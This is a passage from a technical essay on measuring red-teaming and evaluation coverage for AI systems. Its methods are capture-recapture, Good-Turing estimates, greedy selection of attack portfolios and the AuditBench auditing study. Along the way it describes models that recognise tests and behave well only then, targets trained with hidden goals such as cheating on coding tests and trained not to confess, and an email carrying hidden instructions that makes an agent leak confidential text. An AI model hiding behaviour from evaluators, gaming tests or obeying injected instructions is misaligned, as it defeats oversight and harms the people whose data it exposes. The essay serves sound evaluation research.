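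Weighting test cases by hardness is easier to defend as a way to judge tools. An attack that succeeds where all the others fail may use a new method, which might later work on more dangerous requests. Someone funding research on attacks could therefore reasonably pay extra for a success on the limerick.

Using the weights to score the system shifts its score in the wrong direction. The ratings of all ten requests add up to 6, and those of the eight broken ones add up to 4, so the weighted success rate is 67% instead of 80%. The system looks safer because a third of the weight falls on the two requests that nobody broke. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, a success rate should estimate what happens on the requests that attackers are likely to make. Weighting by hardness instead estimates what would happen if attackers preferred requests that rarely work.

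An assessor can instead weight cases by the damage they would do. *DREAM* (2025), a test that puts AI agents through chains of attacks, reports an ordinary attack success rate alongside a measure of severity:

- damage mitigation = 100 − average impact score of the attack chains

Impact runs from 0 to 100, so stealing private data counts for more than revealing something harmless. Someone has to choose these weights by judgement, whereas anyone can calculate hardness from the results table. Averaging can also hide a severe failure, because an agent that suffers an impact of 10 in each of ten chains scores 90, the same as one that suffers an impact of 100 in one chain and none in the other nine.

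## What no tool found

All four attacks in the small grid fail on requests 9 and 10. If the tools were SAT solvers, those two columns would be easy to interpret, because a solver that can't settle a formula within the time limit returns "unknown", which means the question is still open. Rescaling scores to the winner or leaving out unsolved cases may hide the number of open questions from readers, but competition organisers still have it.

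A failed attack usually produces a refusal, which looks the same whether the system is safe on that request or the attacker used the wrong method. So the union is only a lower limit on what can go wrong. If the judge made no mistakes, a union of 8 out of 10 means the true number could be eight, nine or ten. If all four attacks had failed on every request, the true number could be anything from zero to ten.

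Repeating the same attack narrows this range slowly. Against Claude Fable 5.1 without the extra detectors, all 200 attempts by Gray Swan's first attacker failed in nine of the 40 coding scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, all 200 would fail about two times in three. At that rate, an attacker who made 2,000 attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

The model's own behaviour can also hide a failure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, several tools may all miss the same failure, and adding another test it recognises won't help.

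All of these are failures on cases that somebody tried. The grid also has no column for requests that nobody thought of. That gap needs a different remedy, because new attacks on the same ten requests, however many there were, would not reveal that the model also leaks its users' private data.

### Behaviours without a test case

Researchers can look for missing cases by listing what might go wrong and checking which items existing tests cover. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) built such a list from 932 security papers. It sorted 507 types of attack into a matrix of four aims and six techniques, then mapped public benchmarks onto the 24 cells. The three main benchmarks were HarmBench, for harmful requests, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, for instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads.

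| Attacker's aim | Types of attack listed | Techniques tested, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Get harmful output | 377 | 4 |
| Take over the system or its tools | 68 | 1 |
| Steal information | 35 | 1 |
| Disrupt the service | 27 | 0 |

The benchmarks cover at most six cells, two of them only partly. Three more benchmarks cover no additional cells. No benchmark in the audit tests attacks on a model's internal workings. None tests attacks that disrupt the service either, although one published attack makes a model generate 46 times as many tokens, at the operator's expense.

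Six of the 24 cells (25%) contain about 80% of the listed types of attack. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure because the number of types partly reflects what researchers like to study. That objection is fair, but counting cells weights every combination of aim and technique equally, including four untested ones for which the taxonomy lists no attack. The taxonomy also has gaps. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test whether hidden instructions can make an agent leak information, but the taxonomy lists no attack in that cell.

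The list can also come from a legal code, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, which names 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that matter for severe risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to these 22 categories. Five categories had no matching questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. Offensive cyber capabilities had 31, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities had 17.

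These counts are weak evidence about how companies test for such dangers, because most of the six benchmarks test general knowledge or reasoning. The selection also left out the SecureBio biology tests, which Prandi and colleagues list among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The counts are better evidence that a large number of questions can give a false impression of coverage. Prandi and colleagues map 88.2% of the questions to harmful manipulation, but nearly all of those are about factual errors or social bias, and only 642 test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

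Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, instead chose 19 benchmarks to fit the Code's four main risks, so each risk has a score. They acknowledge that some harms may still be weakly represented or absent. Of the 21 users they surveyed, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent.

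*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 state which risks they leave out. It classified 170 as testing known risks with preset triggers and 33 as looking for new examples of risks that people already anticipate. Five covered problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. An assessor could therefore fill every cell of a taxonomy and still miss unforeseen risks.

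### Estimating a total from two searches

For failures within the area that assessors did search, it is sometimes possible to estimate how many they missed. Capture–recapture is a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. For two tools,

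- estimated total = (failures found by the first × failures found by the second) / failures found by both

In the small grid, A breaks six requests and B breaks three. Both break requests 5 and 6, so A found two of B's three. If A also found two thirds of all the vulnerable requests, there are 6 × 3 / 2 = 9 in total. A and B found seven between them, which leaves about two. C found at least one that they both missed, request 8.

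The same calculation for A and its near-copy A2 gives 6 × 6 / 6 = 6. Together they broke six requests, so this estimate would leave none to find, but B and C broke two more. A and A2 overlap completely because they use the same method, so their overlap is not evidence of a complete search.

Even for A and B, the estimate of nine is fragile. If they had shared one request instead of two, it would have been 18, more than the number of requests on the list. Chapman's version of the formula, intended for small counts, adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. It gives (7 × 4 / 3) − 1, or about 8.3. It doesn't help with the larger problem, which is that the method depends on several assumptions:

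- The tools search independently, so a success by one doesn't make a success by the other more or less likely.
- All failures are equally easy to find, at least for one of the tools.
- The set of failures stays the same between searches.
- Assessors can tell when two tools have found the same failure.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a system has 100 failures and each tool finds 45 of them on average. These are the results under three different patterns, using the expected overlap:

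| How easy the failures are to find | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool has a 45% chance on every failure | 20.25 | 100 |
| Both tools have an 80% chance on 50 failures and 10% on the rest | 32.5 | 62 |
| As above, but each tool is good at a different 50 | 8 | 253 |

The true total is the same in all three rows. In the second row, the tools find about 57 different failures and the estimate is 62, so the search looks nearly finished when more than 40 failures remain. In the third row, the estimate is two and a half times too high. An assessor who uses five variations on one jailbreak is in the second row, and one who deliberately picks tools with different strengths is in something like the third. The assessor can't tell which row applies from two lists of findings.

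### What software inspectors learned

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). In an inspection, several people read the same document and list the faults they find. The overlap between their lists is used to estimate how many faults they all missed, which helps the team decide whether to inspect the document again.

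The estimates were usually too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attributed the shortfall to assumptions that software development doesn't completely meet. They improved the estimates with a filtering technique and a correction factor based on experience. A safety assessor would struggle to calculate such a factor, because it requires past systems whose failures were eventually counted.

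Ahrefors and colleagues found that most of the evaluations they reviewed recommended a model that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. But after a decade of research, they still saw a need for experience using these methods in practice. Four auditing agents that all run on the same language model are more like one inspector reading the document four times than four inspectors, so they may not meet the minimum number of inspectors.

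A recent experiment with AI agents shows how much estimates of unrecorded actions depend on having different kinds of evidence. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the software that delivered the logs. The three sources of evidence were two logs that recorded the agents' activity as it happened and the state in which the agents left their environment. A separate record held the true number of actions, so the estimates could be checked.

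With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting all of those as misses gives 269 of 300, or about 90%. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true count in ten of the 277 runs. The same outage had removed records from both logs, so the remaining records matched closely, and the estimates were too low by 54 actions on average.

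Adding a third source doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. Theodoro simulated logs that lost 20% more of the actions that were invisible in the final state. Only 18.7% of the 95% intervals then contained the true value, and the intervals were barely wider than before, so the problem wasn't visible in the output. A model that recognises tests could cause the same problem for a safety portfolio by hiding one failure from every tool while the tools' other findings overlap well.

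Researchers have started applying the method to audits by language models. Theodoro cites *VSAT*, a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima on security audits of web applications, which treats each of several audit "lenses" as a separate capture. This use is appealing because auditors need a way to decide when to stop looking, but different instructions alone don't make the lenses independent. If every lens uses the same language model, a vulnerability that the model can't recognize will probably be missing from every list, and the estimate will be too low.

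False alarms, in contrast, raise the estimate. If A and B each reported one false success, on different requests, their estimated total would rise from 9 to 7 × 4 / 2 = 14. Snyk (2026), a company that sells code scanners, had language models review the same code five times with the same instructions. Of 161 findings that its own scanner didn't report, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five. Some of the 80 may be real vulnerabilities that are hard to find, and some may be mistakes.

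### The chance that the next failure is new

Capture–recapture estimates how many failures exist, which may not be what a developer most needs to know. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes that question from two others, using the example of the naturalist Alexander Corbet. After two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip. The answer depends on the length of the trip, which may leave many rare species undiscovered. The other question is how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species.

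The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers the last question. Applied to failures,

- chance that the next report is of a new failure ≈ s / n

where n is the total number of reports and s is the number of failures with exactly one report. The reasoning is simple. Take any report out of the pile and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had read only the others. It would have been if no other report describes the same failure. This is true of s of the n reports, so a randomly chosen report would have been new with probability s / n.

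For a rough example, we can count each tick in the grid as a report. There are 16 ticks, and only requests 7 and 8 have exactly one, so the estimate is 2/16, or 12.5%. Without A2, there are ten ticks and six requests have exactly one, so the estimate is 6/10, or 60%. Including the copy makes the search look almost finished because it repeats A's successes, much as it did with capture–recapture.

Marcel Böhme applied this estimate to fuzzing in 2018. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to make it crash. When few of the findings have turned up only once, the operator has some reason to stop. But how often a bug turns up depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs, so a bug that the fuzzer almost never triggers could still affect many users.

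Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same formula to reports from people who try software before its release. They argue that s / n is an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered defect, regardless of how many defects there are or how common each one is. The bound is slightly too high on average because it describes a search with one fewer report, which would have left slightly more undiscovered.

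They tested this on invented populations where they knew the answer. In one, there were 20 equally common defects:

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true chance | Samples where the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The averages are very close, but a developer has only one sample. With 25 reports, the supposed upper bound was below the true chance in 47% of samples. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention methods for adding a safety margin, and a developer who wants an actual bound should use one of them.

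The formula estimates the chance that the next report is of a new defect, which can differ from the chance that the next user meets one. The two are the same in these tests because every simulated user meets exactly one defect, but most real users may meet none. Suppose 1,000 testers send 50 reports, and ten defects have one report each. The formula gives 10/50, or 20%, but the more relevant figure for the next user is 10/1,000, or 1%. In this case the bound is safe but far too pessimistic. If 100 testers each met 20 defects, and 100 defects had one report each, the formula would give 5%. The next user would meet about one new defect on average, so the bound would be much too low.

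The formula also needs reports that reflect how many people encountered each defect. Public bug lists are unsuitable because people usually file a defect once, however many users it affects. Most published lists of jailbreaks have the same weakness. Automatic crash records are better, but a chatbot doesn't crash when it gives bad medical advice, so somebody has to review a sample of conversations to find that kind of defect.

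Reviewers also have to decide when two failures are of the same kind. If they file every dangerous chemistry answer under "chemistry", one-offs will be rare and the estimate will be lower than if they make a separate entry for every chemical. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied a related problem in data from wearable sensors. When they divided 14 activities by the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement, they got 78 situations, and a larger share of use fell into poorly covered ones. With a still finer division, about 95% of use was in situations with fewer than five examples.

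For an assessor deciding whether to pay for a second round of testing, Eriksson's remaining question may be the most practical one. For a second search as long as the first, the standard estimate of the number of new findings is

- failures seen once − failures seen twice + failures seen three times − ...

If 40 failures appeared once, 15 twice and 5 three times, the second search should find about 30 new ones. Prediction becomes much harder when the second search is longer than the first, and Eriksson describes this formula as unusable in that case because its results vary so much. Other formulas work for somewhat longer searches, but long-range predictions need an assumption about how common the rarest failures are.

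What counts as an independent observation also matters. Eriksson points out that butterflies of one species tend to turn up together, so it is more plausible to treat each day's catch as independent than each butterfly. Similarly, a red-teamer who finds one jailbreak will often write down several variations of it. An assessor should therefore treat each session as one observation, so that variations of the same jailbreak aren't mistaken for separate confirmations.

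### Attackers who adapt and systems that change

All these estimates assume that future failures will turn up in roughly the same way as past ones. This can be reasonable for a while for accidental failures in ordinary use. A developer who leaves a model unchanged could review a random sample of real conversations each week and use Good–Turing to estimate how often a new kind of failure will appear.

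The assumption fails when someone is deliberately looking for what the tests missed. Suppose a certain phrase unlocks dangerous answers, and ordinary users type it once in ten million conversations. The formula estimates the chance of meeting an undiscovered failure, and this phrase adds only 0.00001 percentage points to that chance. But an attacker who learns the phrase can use it every time. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked almost unbreakable in their original tests. A Good–Turing estimate from those tests would have reflected the old attacks and been of little use in predicting the new ones.

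Capture–recapture has a similar limit. The overlap between two independent red teams' findings can help estimate how many failures teams with their skills and methods could find, but not how many require a technique nobody has invented yet. A low estimate is therefore poor evidence that a system will resist attack. A high estimate is more useful because, once the assessor has ruled out false alarms and specialised tools as the cause, it is a reason to keep searching.

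Changes in use cause a milder version of the problem. If a company gives its chatbot access to email, for example, the old conversations are no longer a fair sample of the new ones. Pal and colleagues treat poor coverage and changing use as separate risks. Their measure estimates before release how much of the expected use is poorly covered, but detecting that people are using the system differently requires monitoring after release.

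Repairs can also expose failures that nobody could have reached before. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that defects hidden behind other defects need no special treatment, because a hidden defect can't be reached by more users than the one in front of it. This is true of the version tested, but not necessarily of the repaired version. Suppose half of the reports concern a crash at sign-in, and every other defect also has several reports. No defect has exactly one report, so the estimate is zero. If the developer repairs the sign-in and the next screen crashes too, everyone the first crash used to stop will encounter an unreported defect.

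The estimate is only a snapshot, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge, so a developer should collect new reports after each repair and whenever an AI agent becomes more capable. An agent that can't log in to a bank account can't misuse it, so tests on that agent reveal little about what a more capable one will do after logging in.

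## Choosing which tools to run together

A developer who has to test again after every repair or upgrade can seldom afford to run every tool each time. The scores in the results table look like a natural guide to which tools to keep, but they can be a poor one. Suppose the budget covers two of the four attacks in the small grid:

| Rule for picking two attacks | Attacks picked | Requests broken |
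|---|---|---|
| Highest individual scores | A and A2 | 6 |
| Highest Shapley values | A and A2 | 6 |
| Highest marginal contributions | B and C | 4 |
| At each step, whichever adds most | A, then B or C | 7 |

No pair of attacks breaks more than seven. An assessor who chooses by individual scores or Shapley values picks both A and A2, which are the same attack. Choosing by marginal contributions is worse, because A and A2 each score 0 and the assessor drops both.

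These three rules fix every tool's score before the assessor has chosen any, but the value of adding a tool depends on which ones are already chosen. The last rule recalculates the scores after each choice. Computer scientists call it greedy selection because each step adds the tool with the largest immediate gain and never undoes an earlier choice.

### Why the greedy rule works

B breaks three requests by itself but adds only one once A is in the portfolio. Union coverage always has these diminishing returns, because any case that a tool adds to a large portfolio is one it would also have added to a smaller part of it. The technical name is submodularity. If f(S) is the coverage of a set of tools S, and T contains everything in S and perhaps more, then for any tool x outside T,

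- f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T)

Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, set out a proof from 1978 that this property limits how badly the greedy rule can do. Suppose the best possible set of k tools covers OPT cases, and the greedy rule has covered g so far. Adding all k of the best tools would raise coverage to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least OPT − g, so at least one of them would add (OPT − g)/k or more. The greedy rule picks a tool that adds at least that much. Each step therefore removes at least 1/k of the remaining shortfall, and after k steps

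- greedy coverage ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × OPT

The guaranteed share is 75% of the best possible coverage for two tools, 70% for three and 67% for five. As the number of tools grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share for every possible results table.

The greedy rule sometimes misses the best set. Suppose attack D breaks requests 1 to 6, E breaks 7 to 12, and F breaks 3 to 9. The rule picks F first, because it breaks seven requests, and then adds E for a total of ten, although D and E together would have broken all twelve.

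An assessor with few tools can avoid this by having a computer check every combination. Thirteen tools, for example, form only 286 sets of three. But choosing ten of the 102 attacks that Cinà and colleagues scored would require checking about 21 trillion sets, while the greedy rule needs 975 calculations.

The guarantee is stronger when the tools overlap less. Dutta and colleagues describe a measure called curvature. For union coverage, it is 1 minus the smallest ratio of a tool's marginal contribution to its individual score. With curvature c, the greedy rule achieves at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the best coverage. The grid has a curvature of 1 because A adds nothing when A2 is present, so the guarantee stays at 63%. Without A2, the smallest ratio is B's 1/3, so the curvature is 2/3 and the guarantee is 73%. If no two tools overlapped, the curvature would be 0 and the greedy rule would always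 find the best set.

An assessor can also weight the cases by the harm they would do, since a weighted sum of submodular scores is still submodular. If request 8 were as serious as ten ordinary requests, the greedy rule would pick C first, then A.

The 63% guarantee is relative to the best set of the same size, drawn from the same tools and scored on the same cases, so the chosen set may find less than 63% of the failures that exist. Requests that none of the candidate tools can break don't affect the calculation, and a tool that got lucky in the first round will look more useful than it is.

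### Tools that cost different amounts

When some tools need more resources than others, always choosing the one with the largest gain can waste the budget. Suppose an assessor has 100 days. One attack takes all 100 days and breaks 11 requests, while a hundred other attacks each take one day and break ten requests that no other attack breaks. An assessor following this greedy rule would choose the 100-day attack and break 11 requests instead of 1,000.

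The obvious fix, picking the tool that adds the most coverage per day and still fits in the time left, can also fail. Suppose A and A2 take four days each, B and C take one day each, and the assessor has four days. The assessor picks B first because it has the best ratio, three broken requests per day. That leaves too little time for A or A2, so the assessor adds C and finishes with four broken requests. Running A alone would have broken six.

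A simple safeguard is to compare the result of the ratio rule with the best single tool that fits the budget, and keep whichever covers more. Dutta and colleagues give a guarantee of about 32% for this, half the earlier figure. In 2004, Sviridenko published a more thorough version that restores the full 63%. It starts from every set of up to three tools within the budget, completes each one with the ratio rule and keeps the best result. The number of calculations grows with the fifth power of the number of tools, which is manageable for a dozen tools.

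Estimating the costs is probably the harder problem for a safety assessor. An automated jailbreak has a fairly predictable price per request, but the cost of a month of expert red-teaming depends on the expert.

### How small a portfolio can be

An assessor may also want to know how much coverage they would lose with a smaller budget. In *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results*, Dang (2022) worked this out for the MiniZinc Challenge, an annual contest for programs that solve problems such as scheduling. Dang notes that each year's contest has 100 instances, five from each of 20 problems, and that the score depends on both speed and solution quality.

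Dang first looked for the smallest set of solvers that matched the performance of all of them together. For each instance, Dang listed the solvers that did best on it, then computed the smallest set with at least one solver from every list. This is the set cover problem, which can be very hard in general but took a few seconds to solve here.

Most entrants were necessary. The smallest set often contained well over 80% of them, and in one track it contained all of them in six of the nine years from 2013 to 2021. This standard is demanding because a solver counts as necessary if it was the fastest on just one instance. Under plain union coverage, three of the four attacks in the grid are enough.

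Dang then found the best set of each smaller size. These are the percentages of the full set's performance that it kept in the contest's "free" track:

| Number of solvers | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1% | 59.7% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 71.7% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 81.0% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 79.2% | 90.2% | 82.9% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| 6 | 96.2% | 96.9% | 92.1% |
| Full performance | 9 solvers | 10 solvers | 9 solvers |

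Running half of the solvers kept most of the performance, and adding the last three or four improved it little. The gold medallist, OR-Tools, was in every set, but the best solver to pair with it was never the runner-up. In 2021 it was Yuck, which had finished second to last in the official ranking.

In all three years, the best set of each size was the next smaller best set plus one more solver, so the greedy rule would have found the best set every time. The 63% guarantee doesn't strictly apply to Dang's percentages, because returns didn't always diminish. In 2021 the second solver added 12.2 points and the third added 13.6. The rule would still have worked, which is some reassurance for assessors whose scores are more complicated than a count of successes.

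A portfolio that matches the full set can still be weak if the full set is weak. The organisers also ran solvers that hadn't entered the contest. In one track in 2020, all the entrants together achieved only 13.5% of the performance of the entrants and these other solvers combined. No method of choosing among the entrants could have made up for that. An assessor who has five variations of one jailbreak is likely to gain more by finding a different kind of attack than by choosing carefully among the five.

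### Running everything or predicting the right tool

Dang assumed that users would run all the chosen solvers in parallel and stop when one succeeded. This requires no knowledge about the instance, but users must either supply enough compute to run every tool at full speed or give each tool only a share of the time. Splitting the time can work well when tools tend to succeed early or not at all, as with the two neural network verifiers that König and colleagues ran for half an hour each.

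The alternative is to let a selector predict the best tool for each case. *SATzilla* describes how to build one for SAT formulas. The version for the 2007 competition started from seven solvers and 4,811 formulas from earlier contests. Its designers ran every solver on every formula for up to 20 minutes and recorded 48 features of each formula. Some features are simple counts, such as the number of variables, while others measure a solver's progress over a run of about a second.

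The designers fitted a regression to these data to predict the logarithm of each solver's running time. Many runs had hit the time limit, so their true times were unknown. The designers estimated how long each of these runs would have taken, refitted the model with the estimates, and repeated both steps until the estimates settled. Treating the runs as if they had finished at the limit would have made slow solvers look faster than they are.

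On a new formula, SATzilla works through these steps:

1. It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds each, in case the formula is easy.
2. It computes the features. If that takes more than a minute, it gives up and runs a backup solver chosen in advance.
3. It predicts each solver's running time and runs the one with the shortest prediction.
4. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

In the first step, two solvers running for seven seconds in total solved more than 60% of the random formulas used to build SATzilla. On a mixed test set, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds per formula, compared with 389 for the best of its seven solvers, and solved 20% more formulas. The gain was smallest on industrial formulas, where it solved 9% more. Features were often slow to compute for these formulas, and SATzilla had to use its backup solver on 15.5% of the test formulas.

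Each added solver is one more that the selector can wrongly choose, so SATzilla's designers tried every subset of their seven solvers. They kept only three for random formulas and four for industrial ones.

A selector for jailbreaks would need features of a request that predict which attack will work on it. Dang points out that researchers have found such features for SAT, but that they may not exist in a new field or work for new solvers. A selector's mistakes would also make the system look safer than it is, since the system would appear to resist a request whenever the selector picked the wrong attack. That seems acceptable when each attempt is very expensive, but otherwise I would run every attack.

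RobustBench runs every attack but reduces the number of runs by giving each one only the cases that earlier attacks failed to break. In the grid, A would run on ten requests, B on the four that A failed to break, and C on the remaining three, for a total of 17 runs instead of 30. But this leaves blanks in the results table, which would not show that B also breaks requests 5 and 6. An assessor needs such overlaps to calculate Shapley values or estimate how many failures remain. It therefore makes sense to fill in the whole table once, use it to choose the tools, and save the shortcut for later rounds.

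### Giving an auditing agent another tool

A language model that investigates another model chooses which tools to use and when. *AuditBench* tested how well this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, training either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess.

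The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), excluding tool output, before making its ten guesses. Each configuration added one tool to ordinary chat and took 896 runs, 16 on each model.

Three of the tools make the target produce unusual kinds of text. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's side of the conversation. With text completion, the target continues a passage outside any conversation. Each tool has a manual version, which the agent operates itself, and an automated version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results.

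| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, manual | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The manual tools made almost no difference, although they use the same techniques as the three best tools. Automation's advantage may come partly from volume, because one call to an automated tool can collect 100 responses from the target. The gap might be smaller if an assessor compared the manual and automated versions on an equal number of target responses.

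The ranking also depends heavily on how the researchers trained the target. Automated text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents but, judging from its overall average, in only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden goal would resemble, so choosing a tool by its average could be a mistake.

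Some tools with modest averages were very useful on particular behaviours. On one model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one run of 16 with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. Chat alone rarely uncovered another planted behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no tool that examined the model's internals helped. With automated user sampling, the target model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

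Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether a fixed batch of each tool's outputs contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often neglect useful tools or use them poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered manual text completion, they never used it. When they could prefill the target's response, they often started it with words the target would probably have said anyway.

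Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read the summaries of Petri's conversations questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to ask about ideas from Petri, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. This helps explain why they did worse than agents with chat alone on the animal welfare behaviour, despite doing much better on excessive deference to users. Steering towards honesty was more harmful because it made targets confess to faults they didn't have, so the agents followed false leads.

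The remaining explanation is that agents can fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other agents read Petri's descriptions of a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and wrongly concluded that it was flattering the user.

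The gap matters for choosing tools because the 63% guarantee assumes that adding a tool never lowers the score. That holds for a union, and it would hold for an ideal agent, which could ignore any tool that didn't help. But a real agent has limited time and can't always tell which tools will help, so adding one may lower its score.

Without that assumption, the greedy rule can fail badly, as in this example adapted from a more abstract one by Dutta and colleagues. Suppose one tool reveals 1.1 behaviours on average, but is so distracting that no other tool helps while the agent has it. Nine other tools reveal one different behaviour each. The greedy rule picks the distracting tool first because 1.1 is more than 1, and then adding other tools doesn't improve the score. The other nine together would have revealed nine behaviours.

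*Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee for such cases, m × (1 − 1/e), where m is the smallest fraction of its score that a portfolio can keep when someone adds tools. Because of the honesty steering, m is at most 0.63 here (22.3/35.5), so the guarantee is at most 40%. The guarantee also assumes diminishing returns, which an agent's tools may not have. A sparse autoencoder's hint about regulation is probably worth much more to an agent that can follow it up by chatting with the target.

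Since each configuration added only one tool, the results don't show which two would work best together in one agent. Testing the best tool with each of the other 11 would take another 9,856 runs. An assessor can avoid the problem by giving each tool to a separate agent and pooling their guesses, although somebody then has to check more guesses. The existing results are enough to estimate what that would achieve. If runs are independent and the success rates are the same for every model with a given behaviour, the chances that at least one of two runs succeeds are:

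| Planted behaviour | Chat alone, twice | Chat alone once, Petri once |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive deference to users | 46% | 74% |
| Concern for animal welfare | 99.6% | 97% |

Replacing the second chat run with a Petri run gains 28 points on one behaviour and loses about two on the other, even though Petri has the lower average. The benefit across all 14 behaviours would be smaller, because these two were chosen for the paper to show how much the agents differed.

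## Drawing one conclusion from proofs, attacks and evaluations

Assessors can pool attacks on one list of requests because every tick in the results table means the same thing. A proof, a successful attack and a measured failure rate have no common unit, so assessors can't compare their sizes and take the largest. A proof covers every input, but only for a narrow property. An attack shows that at least one failure exists, and an evaluation estimates how often failures happen under test conditions.

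Suppose a company wants an AI agent to answer its email, and claims that the agent will leak confidential information in response to fewer than one email in 1,000. Its assessors have three results:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that the mail server never sends a file labelled "confidential" to an outside address | No email, however clever, can cause a leak by that route | The agent could copy the file's text into a reply, or the file could lack a label |
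| An attack in which an instruction hidden in an email made the agent copy confidential text into its reply | The agent can leak | How often such emails will arrive |
| An evaluation in which the agent answered 4,603 ordinary emails without a leak | The leak rate on emails like these is probably below one in 1,000 | Whether real emails will be like these |

Only the evaluation tests the claimed rate directly. If the agent leaked on one email in 1,000, the chance of 4,603 emails without a leak would be 0.999^4603, or about 1%. But the emails in the evaluation were ordinary ones with no hidden instructions. If the attack always works, the claim becomes false as soon as one email in 1,000 contains it. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the attack used a different route from the one the proof covers.

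*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) is the source of the figure of 4,603. It discusses software for protection systems in places such as nuclear power stations, and points out that a single failure can refute a proof but only weaken a statistical result. If a labelled file reached an outsider, the leak would refute the proof. A longer evaluation could still support the same rate with the same 99% confidence if it had 6,635 successes and that one failure.

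### When two methods miss the same fault

Two methods are easier to combine when both look for the same faults. Suppose method A misses 10% of faults on average and method B misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives 2% as the share of faults that both miss. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) show in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that this is correct only if the methods' misses are uncorrelated across faults.

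Let a(i) be the probability that A misses fault i, and b(i) the probability that B misses it. Suppose also that for any given fault, the result of one search has no effect on the other. The chance that both miss fault i is then a(i) × b(i), and the share of all faults that both miss is the average of this product. The covariance of a and b is

- covariance = mean of [ (a(i) − mean of a) × (b(i) − mean of b) ]

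Multiplying out the brackets gives the mean of a(i) × b(i), minus the product of the two means. Hence

- share that both miss = (mean of a × mean of b) + covariance

Suppose A misses half of the faults in one fifth of the cases and none of the others, which gives its average of 10%. B could have an average of 20% in several ways:

| B's misses | On the fifth that A finds hard | On the rest | Covariance | Both miss |
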